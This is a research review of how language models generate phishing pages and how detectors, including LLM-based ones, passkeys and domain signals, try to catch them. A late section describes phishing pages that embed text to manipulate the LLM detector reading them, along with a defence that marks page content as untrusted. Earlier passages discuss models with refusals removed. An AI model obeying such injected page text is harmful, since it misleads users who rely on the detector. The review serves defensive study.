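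This sameness helps defenders, but it can also cause false alarms, because a detector that recognises a model's style will recognise it on legitimate websites too. Lovable reported about 200,000 projects built or updated each day in early 2026, while the phishing sites reported to APWG in the second quarter work out at fewer than 12,000 a day. The figures don't count the same thing, but they suggest that a detector relying only on signs of AI authorship would mostly flag legitimate pages, so it would also need other evidence of fraud.

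Ji and colleagues found that adding the word "phishing" to the request did not change the mix of CSS properties that the modified models used. A page's style can therefore help identify the model that generated it, but not what the user intended.

### The price of likeness

Ji and colleagues recruited 61 people online and showed them pairs of screenshots, each with a genuine login page beside an imitation. Participants rated the similarity from 1 (not similar at all) to 5 (nearly identical), and the average was 2.02. Imitations made by commercial models averaged 2.64, compared with 1.84 for smaller downloadable models and 1.66 for models without refusals. The reasons participants chose most often for their ratings were style, such as colour and lettering, and layout, followed by a missing or broken logo.

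Those ratings probably make the pages look less dangerous than they are. A victim sees only the fake, perhaps on a phone, and has no genuine page beside it to show that the typeface is wrong. The study also reports no ratings for the kits, so it is impossible to say whether the pages that criminals already use successfully would score better than 2.02.

The raters didn't agree closely either. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance, was 0.54. Ji and colleagues call this moderate to good, but Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised against drawing even tentative conclusions below 0.667. Each combination of model and brand had only 10 or 11 ratings. Small differences between individual models are therefore unreliable, but the difference between commercial and other models is large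 enough to trust.

A criminal can get a closer likeness by giving the model a screenshot of the genuine page, but this also makes the fake easier to detect. Pages made from screenshots had average likeness scores of 2.35 to 2.54, depending on what else the model was given, compared with 1.35 to 2.07 for the others. Google's service found logos on 30 per cent of the screenshot-based pages and 13 per cent of the others, while Phishpedia flagged 28 per cent and 10 per cent respectively.

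Part of that gap arises because the four models without refusals could not process images, so their poor pages all fell into the group made without screenshots. The same problem presumably distorts the likeness ratings. For the ten models that could use screenshots, using one still nearly doubled the detection rate, from 15 to 28 per cent, because the model copies the genuine logo. The screenshot-based pages also looked more like one another.

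This trade-off does not always hold. People gave GPT-5.1's Amazon pages an average rating of 3.0, although only 4.2 per cent had a recognisable logo and 7.9 per cent contained the brand's name. Phishpedia flagged 3.2 per cent of them. There are few ratings, but they fit people's accounts of judging pages more by style and layout than by the logo. The two detectors that compare whole pages, the obvious way to catch such fakes, missed most real phishing pages in the 2025 test.

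Ji and colleagues asked about similarity but not trust, so it's also unclear whether a similar-looking page with no name on it would persuade anyone to enter a password.

### Whether better models restore the logo or drop it

As models improve, they should redraw logos more accurately, and detectors that compare logos would then catch more of the generated pages. Training against misuse could have the opposite effect by leading models to leave the brand out.

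GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, included the brand's name on 94 per cent of its pages and a recognisable logo on 64 per cent. GPT-5.1, a stronger model released seven months later, included the name on only 3 to 23 per cent of its pages, depending on the brand, and the logo on 5 per cent. Ji and colleagues inspected its pages and found that most were generic login forms. It also refused more requests than the other commercial models, and many of its pages sent the visitor to another site without storing the login. These results look more like caution than lack of skill, though the experiment can't prove it.

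Evidence from legitimate design work suggests that skill is no longer much of an obstacle. Rusia and colleagues checked each design against the requirements in its brief, and all 15 models met more than 90 per cent of them. GPT-6 Astra met 99.1 per cent, slightly more than the human designers. This measures whether the requested content is there, not whether the page looks like an existing one. On copying, *ScreenProof* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which GPT-4o scored 98.2 for reproducing a page's text but only 85.5 for putting it in the right place. *PhishGen* found a similar pattern, in which names were easy and visual details were hard.

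If skill matters more, generated pages will come to resemble kit pages, and logo detectors should flag both about equally often. Generated pages would then no longer be especially difficult for these detectors, but the detection problem would remain, since Phishpedia missed nearly half the kits and raises too many false alarms for use in a browser.

If caution matters more, the models most capable of imitating a brand will refuse, and criminals will have to add the branding themselves or use weaker models. Adding the genuine logo file would make the page more convincing but would also give a detector an exact copy to match. Ji and colleagues' rule against editing the code excluded such pages, so their figures don't show how often criminals would add the logo.

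Criminals could also choose capable models that don't refuse to write phishing pages. Ji and colleagues could not test this properly, because their models without refusals were all small. Those models complied but wrote poor pages. Their failures on *PhishGen* therefore don't show that a much stronger model would also do badly with its refusals removed.

Pages with the brand's name, colours and layout but no usable logo are difficult for a logo detector. Most of the models in *PhishGen* already generate such pages. These pages will remain a problem however the strongest models develop, unless the detector also reads the brand's name.

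### How long a model's habits last

If a defender learns to recognise the pages of one model, the value of that knowledge depends on how soon criminals change models and how much the next model has in common with the last. Ji and colleagues found that models from the same family, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, chose very similar CSS properties, and that the downloadable models were close to one another even across families. Commercial models varied more, with GPT-5.1 the furthest from the downloadable ones. A signature of the downloadable models might therefore last longer than a signature of the commercial ones.

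Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026), in *Mine, Sample, Render*, show that GPT-5.5's webpages look alike by default, but that the model can produce different designs when a user asks for them. Defenders can therefore count on repetition only from criminals who accept the default. Many probably will because it takes less effort, just as buyers of phishing kits mostly use them unchanged now, but that could change once detectors start to penalise the default.

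Studies of machine-written code in general suggest that its signs don't carry over well from one setting to another. In *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, Djire (2026) tested three dedicated detectors on human solutions to 18 programming problems and on solutions by seven code generators. Two of the detectors labelled almost everything as machine-written, so they got half the answers right without telling human code from machine code. GPT-5-mini, with no training for the task, judged 76 to 96 per cent of the samples correctly, depending on the generator. But its accuracy fell for most generators when Djire told it which features to consider first.

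Djire argues that the detectors failed because they were outdated. The evidence for this is weak, because the experiment used old generators such as ChatGPT and StarCoder and did not test a detector on successive versions of the same model. The experiment does show that a detector's good results in its designers' tests may not hold on different data.

A larger test found a smaller drop in performance. The detector in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), an entry in an annual contest for language-processing systems, had an F-score of 0.993 on code like that in its training set and 0.845 on code in other programming languages and from other fields. On the unfamiliar code, it recognised 94 per cent of the machine-written samples but misclassified 24 per cent of the human-written ones as machine-written. If one page in 10,000 were phishing, a detector with those rates would raise more than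 2,500 false alarms for each phishing page it caught. Webpages differ from the contest's code, and a detector made for them might do better, but it would have to improve greatly before a browser could use it alone.

Defenders can also use language models to prepare for variation instead of looking for traces of it. In *Now You See Me, Now You Don’t*, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had a model rewrite a few hundred malicious scripts without changing what they did. The company's own detector, which had learned the appearance of earlier scripts, then changed its verdict from malicious to benign for 88 per cent of them.

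The researchers next had the model rewrite phishing scripts from 2021 or earlier into 10,000 new versions, which they added to the detector's training set. The retrained detector's detection rate on real scripts from 2022 and later was 10 per cent higher. All the original scripts were older than the test scripts, so the gain is less likely to have come from near-copies in both sets. But Unit 42, which sells the detector, gives no false positive rate and doesn't make clear whether the rise was 10 percentage points or 10 per cent of the earlier rate.

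The result also isn't specific to generated pages, since few phishing scripts from 2022 can have come from a language model. The detector presumably became better at ignoring superficial changes of any origin, which is useful against generated pages because the defender doesn't need to know which model the criminal used. But this works only while the rewritten page's underlying behaviour is still recognisable. Unit 42 rewrote existing scripts without changing their behaviour, whereas a model that writes a whole page from a description may organise it quite differently.

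A test of this would train a detector on pages from some models, then run it on pages from a newer model and on a large set of legitimate login pages to measure false alarms. *PhishGen*'s 28,121 pages would be a good start, but Ji and colleagues plan to remove the generated pages from public access after publication to prevent misuse, so another team would probably have to produce its own.

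## The view that detectors survive by reading what a page claims and asks for

An attacker can use a language model to give every phishing page new code, a new layout and a redrawn logo. The attacker still has to persuade visitors that the page belongs to some organisation and ask them for a password or another secret, on a domain that the organisation doesn't own. Some researchers argue that a detector should look for the claimed identity, the request for a secret and the mismatched domain, however they are presented. PhishIntention already checks all three, but it recognises the brand only from the logo and the credential request only from the page's appearance. Newer detectors also use language models to read the page's text.

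### What a fake can and can't change

*KnowPhish* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the rule that logo detectors follow, but identifies the brand from the page's text as well as its logo. The detector still treats a page as benign if it finds no brand, and it flags a page only if the page also requests credentials. Li and colleagues argue that a phishing page is less likely to succeed if it lacks either a brand claim or a credential request.

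New HTML makes little difference to a detector that follows this rule, and neither does a badly drawn logo if the brand's name is on the page. That could help a great deal, since more than four in five of the generated pages in *PhishGen* had the name in their text. A detector that reads only the text could catch at most that share, but it could catch far fewer and still do much better than Phishpedia did on those pages.

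The rule fails when a page names no brand, which is true of most of GPT-5.1's pages in *PhishGen*. It also fails when criminals hack the brand's own website and put the fake page there, because the domain is then correct.

Ji and Kim (2025) provide partial evidence of how often real phishing pages meet the two conditions. In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, they sorted 19,131 phishing pages from 2024 by content. About 89 per cent had a logo, but only half had a login form, and 7.8 per cent had neither. The brand claim is therefore the more dependable sign, at least on the first page a visitor sees, though some of the pages without a form presumably had a button leading to one. Ji and Kim kept at most three pages from each group of near-identical screenshots, so these shares describe the variety of designs rather than what victims most often encounter.

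Some phishing pages don't use a brand, so a detector that only compares brands with domains has nothing to check. *MemoPhishAgent* (Chen, Kafai and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Amazon and Purdue University, accounts for generic offers of this kind, such as free gift cards.

### A reference list built in advance

A detector that can read a brand's name still needs information about which domains belong to that brand. Li and colleagues compared the 283 brands in the Phishpedia collection with 391 brands in phishing pages that APWG received at the end of 2022, and found only 118 in both. However, almost all the brands in the later set belonged to the same ten industries, including finance, telecommunications and postal services.

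Li and colleagues therefore built a reference list from industries instead of past victims. Their program searches Wikidata, a public database of facts, for every organisation in categories such as "bank", and adds other companies whose websites are popular. The result covers about 20,000 brands, compared with 277 on the list that came with Phishpedia and PhishIntention. For each brand, the program collects:

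- logos, from Wikidata, the brand's own site and an image search;
- domains, including those of parent companies and subsidiaries, so that a Meta logo on facebook.com raises no alarm;
- aliases, meaning other names for the same brand, such as "DBS" for DBS Bank.

The detector then handles each page in four steps:

1. A language model reads the address and the HTML, without scripts and styling, and writes a summary covering the apparent brand and any credential request.
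2. A smaller language model, trained on labelled pages, uses the summary and the HTML to decide whether the page requests credentials. A login button that leads to a form counts. If there is no request, the page passes.
3. A logo matcher compares the page's logo with the stored ones. If none matches, the detector looks up the brand name from the summary among the stored aliases.
4. If the detector has found a brand, it compares the page's domain with the brand's domains and flags the page if it is not among them. If it has found no brand, the page passes.

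One example in the paper is a fake page for the telecommunications company Etisalat. The logo on the page didn't match the logos a search for the company returned, so DynaPhish could not add Etisalat to its list. The language model read the name in the HTML, and the new list supplied the domain.

Li and colleagues tested this on 5,000 phishing pages from the second half of 2023, which imitated 440 brands, and 5,000 legitimate pages. Phishpedia caught 40.2 per cent of the phishing pages with its original list and 72.8 per cent with the new one. The full detector caught 86.9 per cent, but only 70.0 per cent without its text step and 71.7 per cent without its logo step. Many of the phishing pages evidently had a usable logo or a usable name but not both.

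In this test, where half the pages were phishing pages, removing the credential check raised the detection rate to 91.2 per cent and hardly changed precision. The check was more useful when Li and colleagues ran the detector on 10,000 pages from web traffic in Singapore. With the check, the detector found 681 phishing pages and raised 18 false alarms. Without it, the detector found 743 and raised 130. Phishpedia with its original list found 17 phishing pages in the same sample.

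The detector missed 655 phishing pages in the main test. In 54 per cent of these cases it could not identify a brand, because the logo was unfamiliar or absent and the language model found no name or the wrong one. Another 30 per cent failed the credential check. The rest imitated organisations missing from the list.

### The model's own knowledge in place of a list

A language model is trained on a large part of the web, so it may be able to match brands to their domains without a list. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) built the detector PhishLLM on this assumption in *Less Defined Knowledge and More True Alarms*.

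PhishLLM first finds the logo in the screenshot and turns it into words, using one program to read any lettering and another to describe the picture. For the T-Mobile logo, the programs produced "t" and "a white letter t on a pink background". Given both, GPT-3.5 answered with the domain t-mobile.com.

Language models sometimes make up answers, so PhishLLM checks that the domain the model names exists, searches Google for images of its logo and compares them with the logo on the page. These checks reduced the share of named brands that were wrong from 22 per cent to zero, but they also reduced the share of pages whose brand the model recognised from 74 to 65 per cent.

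To detect a credential request, PhishLLM reads the visible text in the screenshot, and its language model checks for words such as "password" together with words such as "sign in". If there is no request, another model chooses the button most likely to lead to a login page, and PhishLLM clicks it and starts again.

Before issuing a warning, PhishLLM checks whether Google has indexed the page's domain. If so, it treats the domain as another one belonging to the brand, on much the same reasoning as DynaPhish. It skips this check for hosting services where anyone can publish a page.

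On the kits from the DynaPhish study and a similar number of legitimate pages, PhishLLM caught 75.0 per cent of the phishing pages and raised no false alarms. Phishpedia caught 74.0 per cent with DynaPhish's growing list, so the model's knowledge added little there.

PhishLLM helped much more on new websites. For 30 days, Liu and colleagues ran it on 3,000 sites a day that had just received TLS certificates. It found 1,340 phishing pages, compared with 178 for Phishpedia and 107 for PhishIntention. Of those 1,340 pages, 1,105 imitated brands that were not on the older detectors' list, 939 brands in all. This weakens Lin and colleagues' argument that a short list is enough because criminals prefer famous brands. But the counts don't reflect how many people each page reached, so famous brands may still account for most of the victims.

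One campaign in that trial shows the kind of variation PhishLLM can tolerate. The pages imitated Facebook in several languages, used an outdated layout and gave their input fields random names in the code. A detector that relied on field names would have had trouble, but the visible page still showed the brand and a login prompt.

PhishLLM starts from a logo, which is a weakness on generated pages. If a model has written "PayPal" in ordinary text, PhishLLM depends on its logo finder treating that text as a logo. KnowPhish avoids this problem by reading the name in the HTML, though it would miss a name that appears only in an image.

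PhishLLM caught 2,434 of 2,773 pages on public phishing lists. More than half of the 339 misses were cryptocurrency pages, which ask visitors to scan a code, install a malicious app or connect a digital wallet instead of requesting credentials in the usual sense. Cloaking and failures to find the logo each accounted for 15 per cent of the misses. These cases still fit the idea that a fake must ask for something, but that idea has to cover more than requests for passwords.

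### Letting the model choose what to check

Both detectors follow a fixed sequence of steps. An agent is a system in which a language model uses tools, such as a web search, to collect evidence. *PhishAgent* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to interpret the output of such tools. According to Chen and colleagues, this makes the result more reliable, but the agent can't adapt its choice of evidence much to what it has already found.

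Their own agent, MemoPhishAgent, has five tools, which read the page's text, inspect the whole screenshot, inspect single images, search the web, and list links and redirects that may lead to a hidden malicious page. After each result, the language model decides whether to gather more evidence and which tool to use next. Chen and colleagues compared it with an agent that used the same tools in a fixed order. The fixed-order agent caught more phishing pages than a language model given a single prompt, but it also raised many more false alarms.

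MemoPhishAgent also stores a few keywords describing the page (such as "apple login") from each past case, along with the tools it used and its verdict. For a new page, it looks for past cases with similar keywords. If there are enough, it returns the majority verdict without investigating. If there are only a few, it uses them as examples, and if there are none, it investigates from the start.

This approach again compares pages with earlier fakes, but it compares what the pages are about, so rewriting the code should make little difference. However, a genuine Apple login page could produce the same keywords as a fake one. If most of the stored cases were fakes, the vote would go against the genuine page.

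MemoPhishAgent caught 98.6 per cent of the phishing pages in Li and colleagues' test set and 93.6 per cent of the DynaPhish kits. However, its accuracy figures imply that it also flagged about 12.5 per cent of the legitimate pages in the first set and 28 per cent in the second. Chen and colleagues accept more false alarms because their system examines only links that already look suspicious, about 60,000 a week, and a separate service checks its verdicts. In that role, the system catches 91.4 per cent of phishing pages.

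High scores on the two test sets don't show that a detector has to read the page, because a model given only the web address was more accurate than MemoPhishAgent on both. On links from social media, where criminals often use shortened addresses and shared hosting services, MemoPhishAgent caught more phishing pages than the address-only model, which caught 80.4 per cent.

### Asking a general model for a verdict

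A defender could instead ask a language model whether a page is phishing. Ji and Kim gave six models the address, screenshot and simplified HTML of their 19,131 phishing pages and of 243 legitimate sites, and allowed them to answer "uncertain". They also ran Phishpedia and PhishIntention on the same pages after adding 190 brands to the reference list. The table leaves out the two weakest models.

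| Detector | Phishing pages flagged | Legitimate sites flagged | Legitimate sites "uncertain" | Seconds per phishing page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.9% | 2.9% | 22.2% | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.5% | 6.2% | 4.5% | 2.7 |
| Llama | 70.1% | 6.6% | 0% | 4.3 |
| Qwen | 65.2% | 1.2% | 30.9% | 5.9 |
| Phishpedia | 43.2% | 1.2% | 0% | 1.3 |
| PhishIntention | 31.8% | 0.4% | 0% | 1.4 |

The two commercial models caught more than twice as many phishing pages as the logo detectors. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably do better. The false positive rates are much less certain. GPT-4.1 flagged seven of 243 legitimate sites, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 6 per cent. It was also unsure about more than a fifth of the legitimate sites, and a browser would have to either warn about those or let them through.

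The explanations for all seven of GPT-4.1's false alarms included the site's request for data. Genuine login pages also request data, so the verdict depends on knowing whether the domain is the right one. Ji and Kim attribute some of the errors to gaps in the models' knowledge of brands.

The models were much better at the narrower task of naming the brand. From the screenshot alone, GPT-4.1 named the right brand for 94.0 per cent of phishing pages, Gemini for 94.5 per cent and Qwen for 92.0 per cent. GPT-4.1 named the right brand for 68.1 per cent from the HTML alone and 28.8 per cent from the address alone. Adding the address and the HTML to the screenshot lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 94.0 to 91.8 per cent.

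Qwen, which defenders can download and run on their own computers, was almost as good as the commercial models at naming brands, but it caught far fewer phishing pages when asked for a verdict. These results suggest asking the model only which brand a page presents and letting an ordinary program compare the domains, as KnowPhish does. They also favour reading the screenshot over the HTML, which KnowPhish reads first.

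### Pages altered to mislead detectors

Kulkarni, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *From ML to LLM*, tested whether a language model handles altered pages better. Their tool, PhishOracle, takes a legitimate page and adds randomly chosen features of phishing pages, including changes to the code and to the logo's appearance. People mistook about 48 per cent of the resulting pages for legitimate ones.

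A classifier that used features of the address and HTML caught 98.3 per cent of ordinary phishing pages and 70.9 per cent of the altered ones. VisualPhishNet's detection rate fell from 88.4 to 72.9 per cent, and Phishpedia's from 81.6 to 40 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Flash identified the brand from the HTML and then checked the domain, and its rate fell only from 73.8 to 67.6 per cent.

The language model's performance fell the least, and Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that it is more robust, but it started lowest and still ended below two of the three older detectors. Judging by its precision, it flagged about 12 per cent of the 1,000 legitimate pages in the altered-page test, compared with about 1 per cent for the feature classifier. The visual detectors were also tested on far fewer altered pages, 107 for VisualPhishNet and 170 for Phishpedia. The language model's stability is probably real,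 since altering a logo doesn't remove the brand's name from the code, but this detector was too inaccurate to be useful.

Li and colleagues tried to hide the text of 200 phishing pages from their detector. Normally the language model named the right brand on 81 per cent of the pages. Misspelling the text lowered this to 72 per cent. Replacing all the text with pictures lowered it to 5 per cent, and switching to a model that could read the screenshot raised it to 60 per cent. PhishLLM reads the screenshot from the start, and replacing the text of buttons and links with pictures didn't affect its detection rate.

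None of these studies tested its detector on pages known to come from a language model. The case that detectors can catch such pages by reading them therefore rests on how many generated pages name a brand, and on tests with pages that people or simpler programs made.

### Cost and delay

Language models are slow for a check that has to finish within a few hundred milliseconds. KnowPhish took 2.0 seconds per page, PhishLLM 3.2 seconds and MemoPhishAgent 4.5 seconds. These timings depend heavily on equipment and outside services, and Chen and colleagues measured 22.4 seconds for PhishLLM with their own setup.

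PhishLLM cost $6.14 per 1,000 pages at 2024 prices, or about $220 a year for somebody who opens 100 pages a day. However, search queries accounted for $5 of the $6.14, and the cost of the language model is likely to keep falling. Ji and Kim paid 20 times as much per unit of input for GPT-4.1 as for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was slightly better at naming brands.

One response is to run the model outside the browser. A crawler can check new websites, as in the PhishLLM trial, and send the results to a blocklist. This works if many victims receive the same address, but it does little against a page made for one visitor, because nobody else will use the address by the time it is on the list.

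The other reply is to use a smaller model. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, KnowPhish's detection rate fell only from 86.9 to 85.4 per cent. In PhishLLM the same model did much worse at recognising brands and finding credential requests, but small models have improved a great deal since then. PhishLang, which is much smaller still, already classifies a page on the user's computer in about 0.6 seconds, though it doesn't identify the brand.

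Comparing a claimed identity with a list can also be fast. *PiMRef* (2025) checks an email's claimed sender against a knowledge base and takes a median of 0.05 seconds per message.

### Unfamiliar brands and false alarms

A detector can't check the domain of a brand it doesn't know. About 16 per cent of KnowPhish's misses, or roughly 100 pages, imitated organisations that weren't in Wikidata, such as Minnesota's unemployment insurance scheme. GPT-4 identified slightly more brands correctly than GPT-3.5, but the detection rate stayed the same because some of those brands or their aliases were missing from the list.

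PhishLLM has no such list, and Liu and colleagues tested it on websites ranked around 100,000th in popularity. It recognised 70 per cent of the brands on those sites, compared with 65 per cent for the most popular sites. That is encouraging, but sites at that rank are still fairly well known, and many local businesses and credit unions rank far lower.

Legitimate small businesses can also look suspicious to a detector. *Adaptive Linguistic Prompting (ALP) Enhances Phishing Webpage Detection* (Bhargude, Gonehal and colleagues, 2025) includes GPT-4o's assessment of a small car-electronics company's website. The model found no logo and noted that the company was not widely known. It counted both as suspicious but classified the site as benign, with a confidence of 6.5 out of 10.

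False alarms are the most serious objection to this view. The table shows how many false alarms each detector would raise for every phishing page it caught if, as in the earlier example, one visit in 10,000 went to a phishing page.

| Detector and test | Detection rate | False positive rate | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhishLLM, newly certified sites | 70% | about 0.08% | 11 |
| KnowPhish, main test set | 86.9% | 1.9% | 220 |
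| GPT-4.1 | 93.9% | 2.9% | 310 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.5% | 6.2% | 680 |
| MemoPhishAgent, KnowPhish's test set | 98.6% | 12.5% | 1,300 |

This order is nearly the reverse of the order by detection rate. PhishLLM did best by a wide margin, but its figures come from new websites, many of which have little on them that could cause a false alarm. KnowPhish's false positive rate in the Singapore sample was only about 0.2 per cent, which would mean roughly 20 false alarms per catch if its detection rate there matched the main test. At least 7 per cent of that sample were phishing pages, so it can't have been ordinary browsing.

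In *SoK*, Alam, Rahman and colleagues reviewed 55 academic detectors that use AI and found that many risk more false alarms in practice because their designers tested them on too narrow a range of legitimate pages. Ji and Kim's 243 legitimate sites are also too narrow a range, since they all belong to brands that criminals imitate and that a large model is likely to know.

KnowPhish identified the wrong brand in 45 per cent of its false alarms, and in another 43 per cent the page was on a genuine domain missing from the list. The researchers used public registration records to find genuine domains, but those records include the owner's name for at most 27 per cent of popular sites.

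PhishLLM's check of Google's index addresses the second cause. Liu and colleagues tested it on 300 domains belonging to 100 brands that each use several. The detector linked 86 per cent of the domains to a brand, and the index check prevented a false alarm in each of those cases. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a fake on a hacked legitimate site also passes the check. The detector could therefore miss a considerable number of fakes wherever criminals still use many hacked sites.

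### Text that influences the model

Because criminals control everything on a phishing page, they can include text that influences the language model reading it. Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, propose a defence called InjectDefuser. It marks the page's content as untrusted data and tells the model to ignore any instructions there. It also gives the model the likely brand's genuine domains from a trusted list, so that the model relies less on its own knowledge, and rejects answers that are not in the expected format. The defence reduced the success of such attacks on several models, though Koide and colleagues don't expect it to remove the weakness altogether.

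PhishLLM includes a simpler version of the first measure. With it, the system recognised 91 per cent of credential requests despite the interfering text, compared with 3 per cent without it and 92 per cent on unaltered pages. Stricter instructions helped KnowPhish less. In the worst case, interfering text cut the share of brands that its language model named correctly from 81 to 55.5 per cent, and the stricter instructions raised it only to 63.5 per cent. KnowPhish still had its logo matcher, which the interfering text couldn't affect, but on a generated page without a recognisable logo, a detector may have only text to examine.

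## The view that the defence belongs outside the page

Detectors that check which organisation a page appears to belong to and what information it requests still rely on the page's address being wrong. But in some attacks the victim logs in at the organisation's real address, and a detector that examines the login page will correctly find nothing wrong with it. This is the main argument for moving the defence from the page to the login itself and to the domains, certificates and servers that criminals need.

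### Attacks on a genuine login

A relay attack places the criminal's server between the victim and the genuine site. The server passes on the username, password and one-time code as the victim types them, and the genuine site sends back a session token, the piece of data that keeps a browser logged in. The criminal keeps the token and can use the account without logging in again. In many relay attacks the server also passes the genuine site's pages back, so the victim sees the real login page at the wrong address. A one-time code doesn't stop the attack, because the criminal uses it within seconds.

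Tycoon 2FA rented out tools for stealing logins in this way from at least 2023. Microsoft's *Defending the gates* (2026) describes how the service combined ready-made page templates with tools that captured passwords and codes in real time. By mid-2025 it accounted for about 62 per cent of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked. Microsoft links it to roughly 96,000 victims since 2023, including more than 55,000 Microsoft customers.

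A criminal who relays the genuine page doesn't need a language model to write a fake one. But a reference-based detector should catch a relayed page easily, since the page shows the brand's exact logo on a domain the brand doesn't own. Relay attacks defeat one-time codes but leave page detectors about as effective as before, with the same problems of cloaking, short campaigns and false alarms.

Device-code phishing is harder to detect because both the login page and its address are genuine. Microsoft lets people sign in on devices without a proper keyboard, such as smart TVs and printers. The device shows a short code, which the user enters on Microsoft's website with a phone or computer before approving the sign-in. In the attack, a message gives the victim a pretext for entering a code from a sign-in that the criminal started. The victim enters it on Microsoft's real page and completes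 the usual checks, including any second factor. Microsoft then gives the criminal's session access to the account.

EvilTokens, which appeared in February 2026, sold this as a service for $1,500 up front and $500 a month. According to IntelFusions' *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes* (2026), the kit broke into 12,000 inboxes at more than 10,000 organisations before Microsoft helped take it down in September, or about 1,700 inboxes a month. Tycoon 2FA had at least 2,500 victims a month, so the older method was probably still the larger problem.

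But device-code phishing was growing quickly. Vekaria, Archa and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Device Code Phishing Campaigns Surge with EvilTokens Toolkit*, counted more than 50,000 campaigns between March and early May. Okta, which sells login software, cites a fifteenfold rise since the start of the year and reports signs that some criminals have switched from relay attacks to device-code phishing. These figures come from companies that sell protection, and a fifteenfold rise from a very low level can still be small in absolute terms.

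EvilTokens used its own web pages to show victims the code before the real login page opened. Vekaria and colleagues list DocuSign and Microsoft among the brands the campaigns impersonated. A detector such as PhishIntention could recognise the brand and the wrong domain on such a page, but it would find no credential request. It would follow the link to Microsoft's login page and accept it as legitimate because the domain is Microsoft's.

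A designer could also teach the detector to treat a sign-in code as suspicious. *A real Microsoft page, a real code, and a stranger* (Heaton, 2026) describes a version of the attack where this wouldn't help, because the message itself contains the code and the criminal needs no page. Heaton recommends a Microsoft 365 setting that blocks sign-ins by device code. An organisation that signs in its meeting-room equipment this way would presumably need to make exceptions.

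### Why a passkey fails on the wrong domain

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of linked numbers. When a bank's customer creates one, the customer's device generates a private key, which the customer never sees, and a public key, which it sends to the bank. The device also records the bank's domain. Each login then works as follows:

1. The bank's website sends the browser a challenge, a random number that it uses only once.
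2. The browser checks the domain it is actually connected to, and looks for a passkey created for that domain.
3. If there is one, the customer approves the login with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and the device signs the challenge together with the domain.
4. The bank uses the public key to check the signature. It also checks that the challenge is the one it sent and that the domain is its own.

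In simplified form, the device computes

σ = Sign(*k*, *domain* ‖ *challenge*),

where *k* is the private key and ‖ means that the two items are joined end to end. Nobody can produce a valid σ for the bank's domain without *k*, and changing either item afterwards makes the signature invalid.

On a fake page the login stops at step 2. The browser is connected to the criminal's domain, for which the customer has no passkey. The page can request the bank's passkey by name, but the browser blocks the request because the bank's domain doesn't match the criminal's. The procedure doesn't depend on what the page looks like or who wrote its code, so even a perfect copy fails.

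A relay attack fails for the same reason. The criminal can pass on a genuine challenge from the bank, but the customer's browser is still connected to the criminal's server. Even if a faulty browser let the device sign, the signed message would contain the criminal's domain, and the bank would reject it at step 4. The criminal also can't trick the customer into handing over a code, because there is none to read out or type in.

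This check tests whether two domains match, not how similar they are, so a bakery's website never sets off a warning by resembling a bank's. Passkeys therefore avoid the base-rate problem that limits page detectors. They fail in other ways, such as when a customer loses the phone that held the passkey.

A password manager makes much the same comparison. It stores the domain with each password and offers to fill in the password only where the domain matches, so it offers nothing on a fake page, however good the copy. But a customer who believes the page is genuine can still type or paste the password in by hand. The only warning is the missing offer, and that sometimes happens on genuine sites too, for instance after a company moves its login page to a new domain. People who have had to paste a password into a genuine page will probably do the same on a fake one.

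Neither password managers nor passkeys stop device-code phishing. The victim's browser really is on Microsoft's domain, so the password manager correctly fills in the password and the passkey correctly signs the challenge. A passkey binds the login to a domain, but nothing binds the device code to the person approving it. Putting the defence in the login therefore works only if every login method has such a binding.

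### What domains and certificates reveal

Even where people still use passwords, a defender can look for signs of fraud in how criminals set up their sites. The *PhiShark2026* collection (Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues, 2026) allows a comparison between 33,387 scans of live phishing pages from April to August 2026 and 34,115 scans of presumably legitimate pages.

Domain age best separates phishing sites from legitimate ones. Among sites on their own domains, 21.0 per cent of the phishing domains were no more than a week old, while 91.5 per cent of the legitimate ones were over five years old. When Çolhak and colleagues compared only simple pages, the legitimate domain in a random pair was still older about 92 per cent of the time.

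Blocking pages on domains less than eight days old would catch few phishing pages, though. The researchers had a registration date for only 13,785 of the phishing scans, so the rule would have caught about 9 per cent of all the phishing scans. This fits the 16-day median that *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* found between registration and blocklisting. That study also found that about a third of phishing domains belonged to legitimate sites that criminals had hacked. The rule could miss these because their owners had registered the domains before the attack.

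The other signals are weaker. The table gives the figures for sites on their own domains. It also gives the number of false alarms for each phishing page caught, if one visit in 10,000 went to a phishing page and the legitimate sites people visit resembled those in the collection.

| Signal | Phishing sites | Legitimate sites | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another domain in the collection uses the same certificate | 11.8% | 1.4% | 1,200 |
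| Domain not set up to receive email | 70.3% | 13.3% | 1,900 |
| Site sends none of 12 common security instructions to the browser | 44.3% | 22.9% | 5,200 |
| Certificate from the free issuer Let's Encrypt | 68.0% | 38.3% | 5,600 |
| Certificate valid for 91 days or less | 92.8% | 61.3% | 6,600 |

None of these signals could justify a browser warning on its own. A detector could combine them, but Çolhak and colleagues don't test one, and the signals overlap because a hastily built site tends to show several at once.

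The choice of legitimate sites also matters a great deal. Çolhak and colleagues drew theirs from a ranking of the ten million most linked-to domains, which favours old and well-kept sites. *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains* (Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) compared 762 Danish phishing domains with two groups of legitimate ones. The phishing domains differed from popular sites on several features but often resembled little-visited ones. The researchers found a certificate for 35 per cent of the phishing domains, 43 per cent of the little-visited ones and 88 per cent of the popular ones. No single feature was reliable, and the false alarms from a detector built on such features would tend to fall on small businesses.

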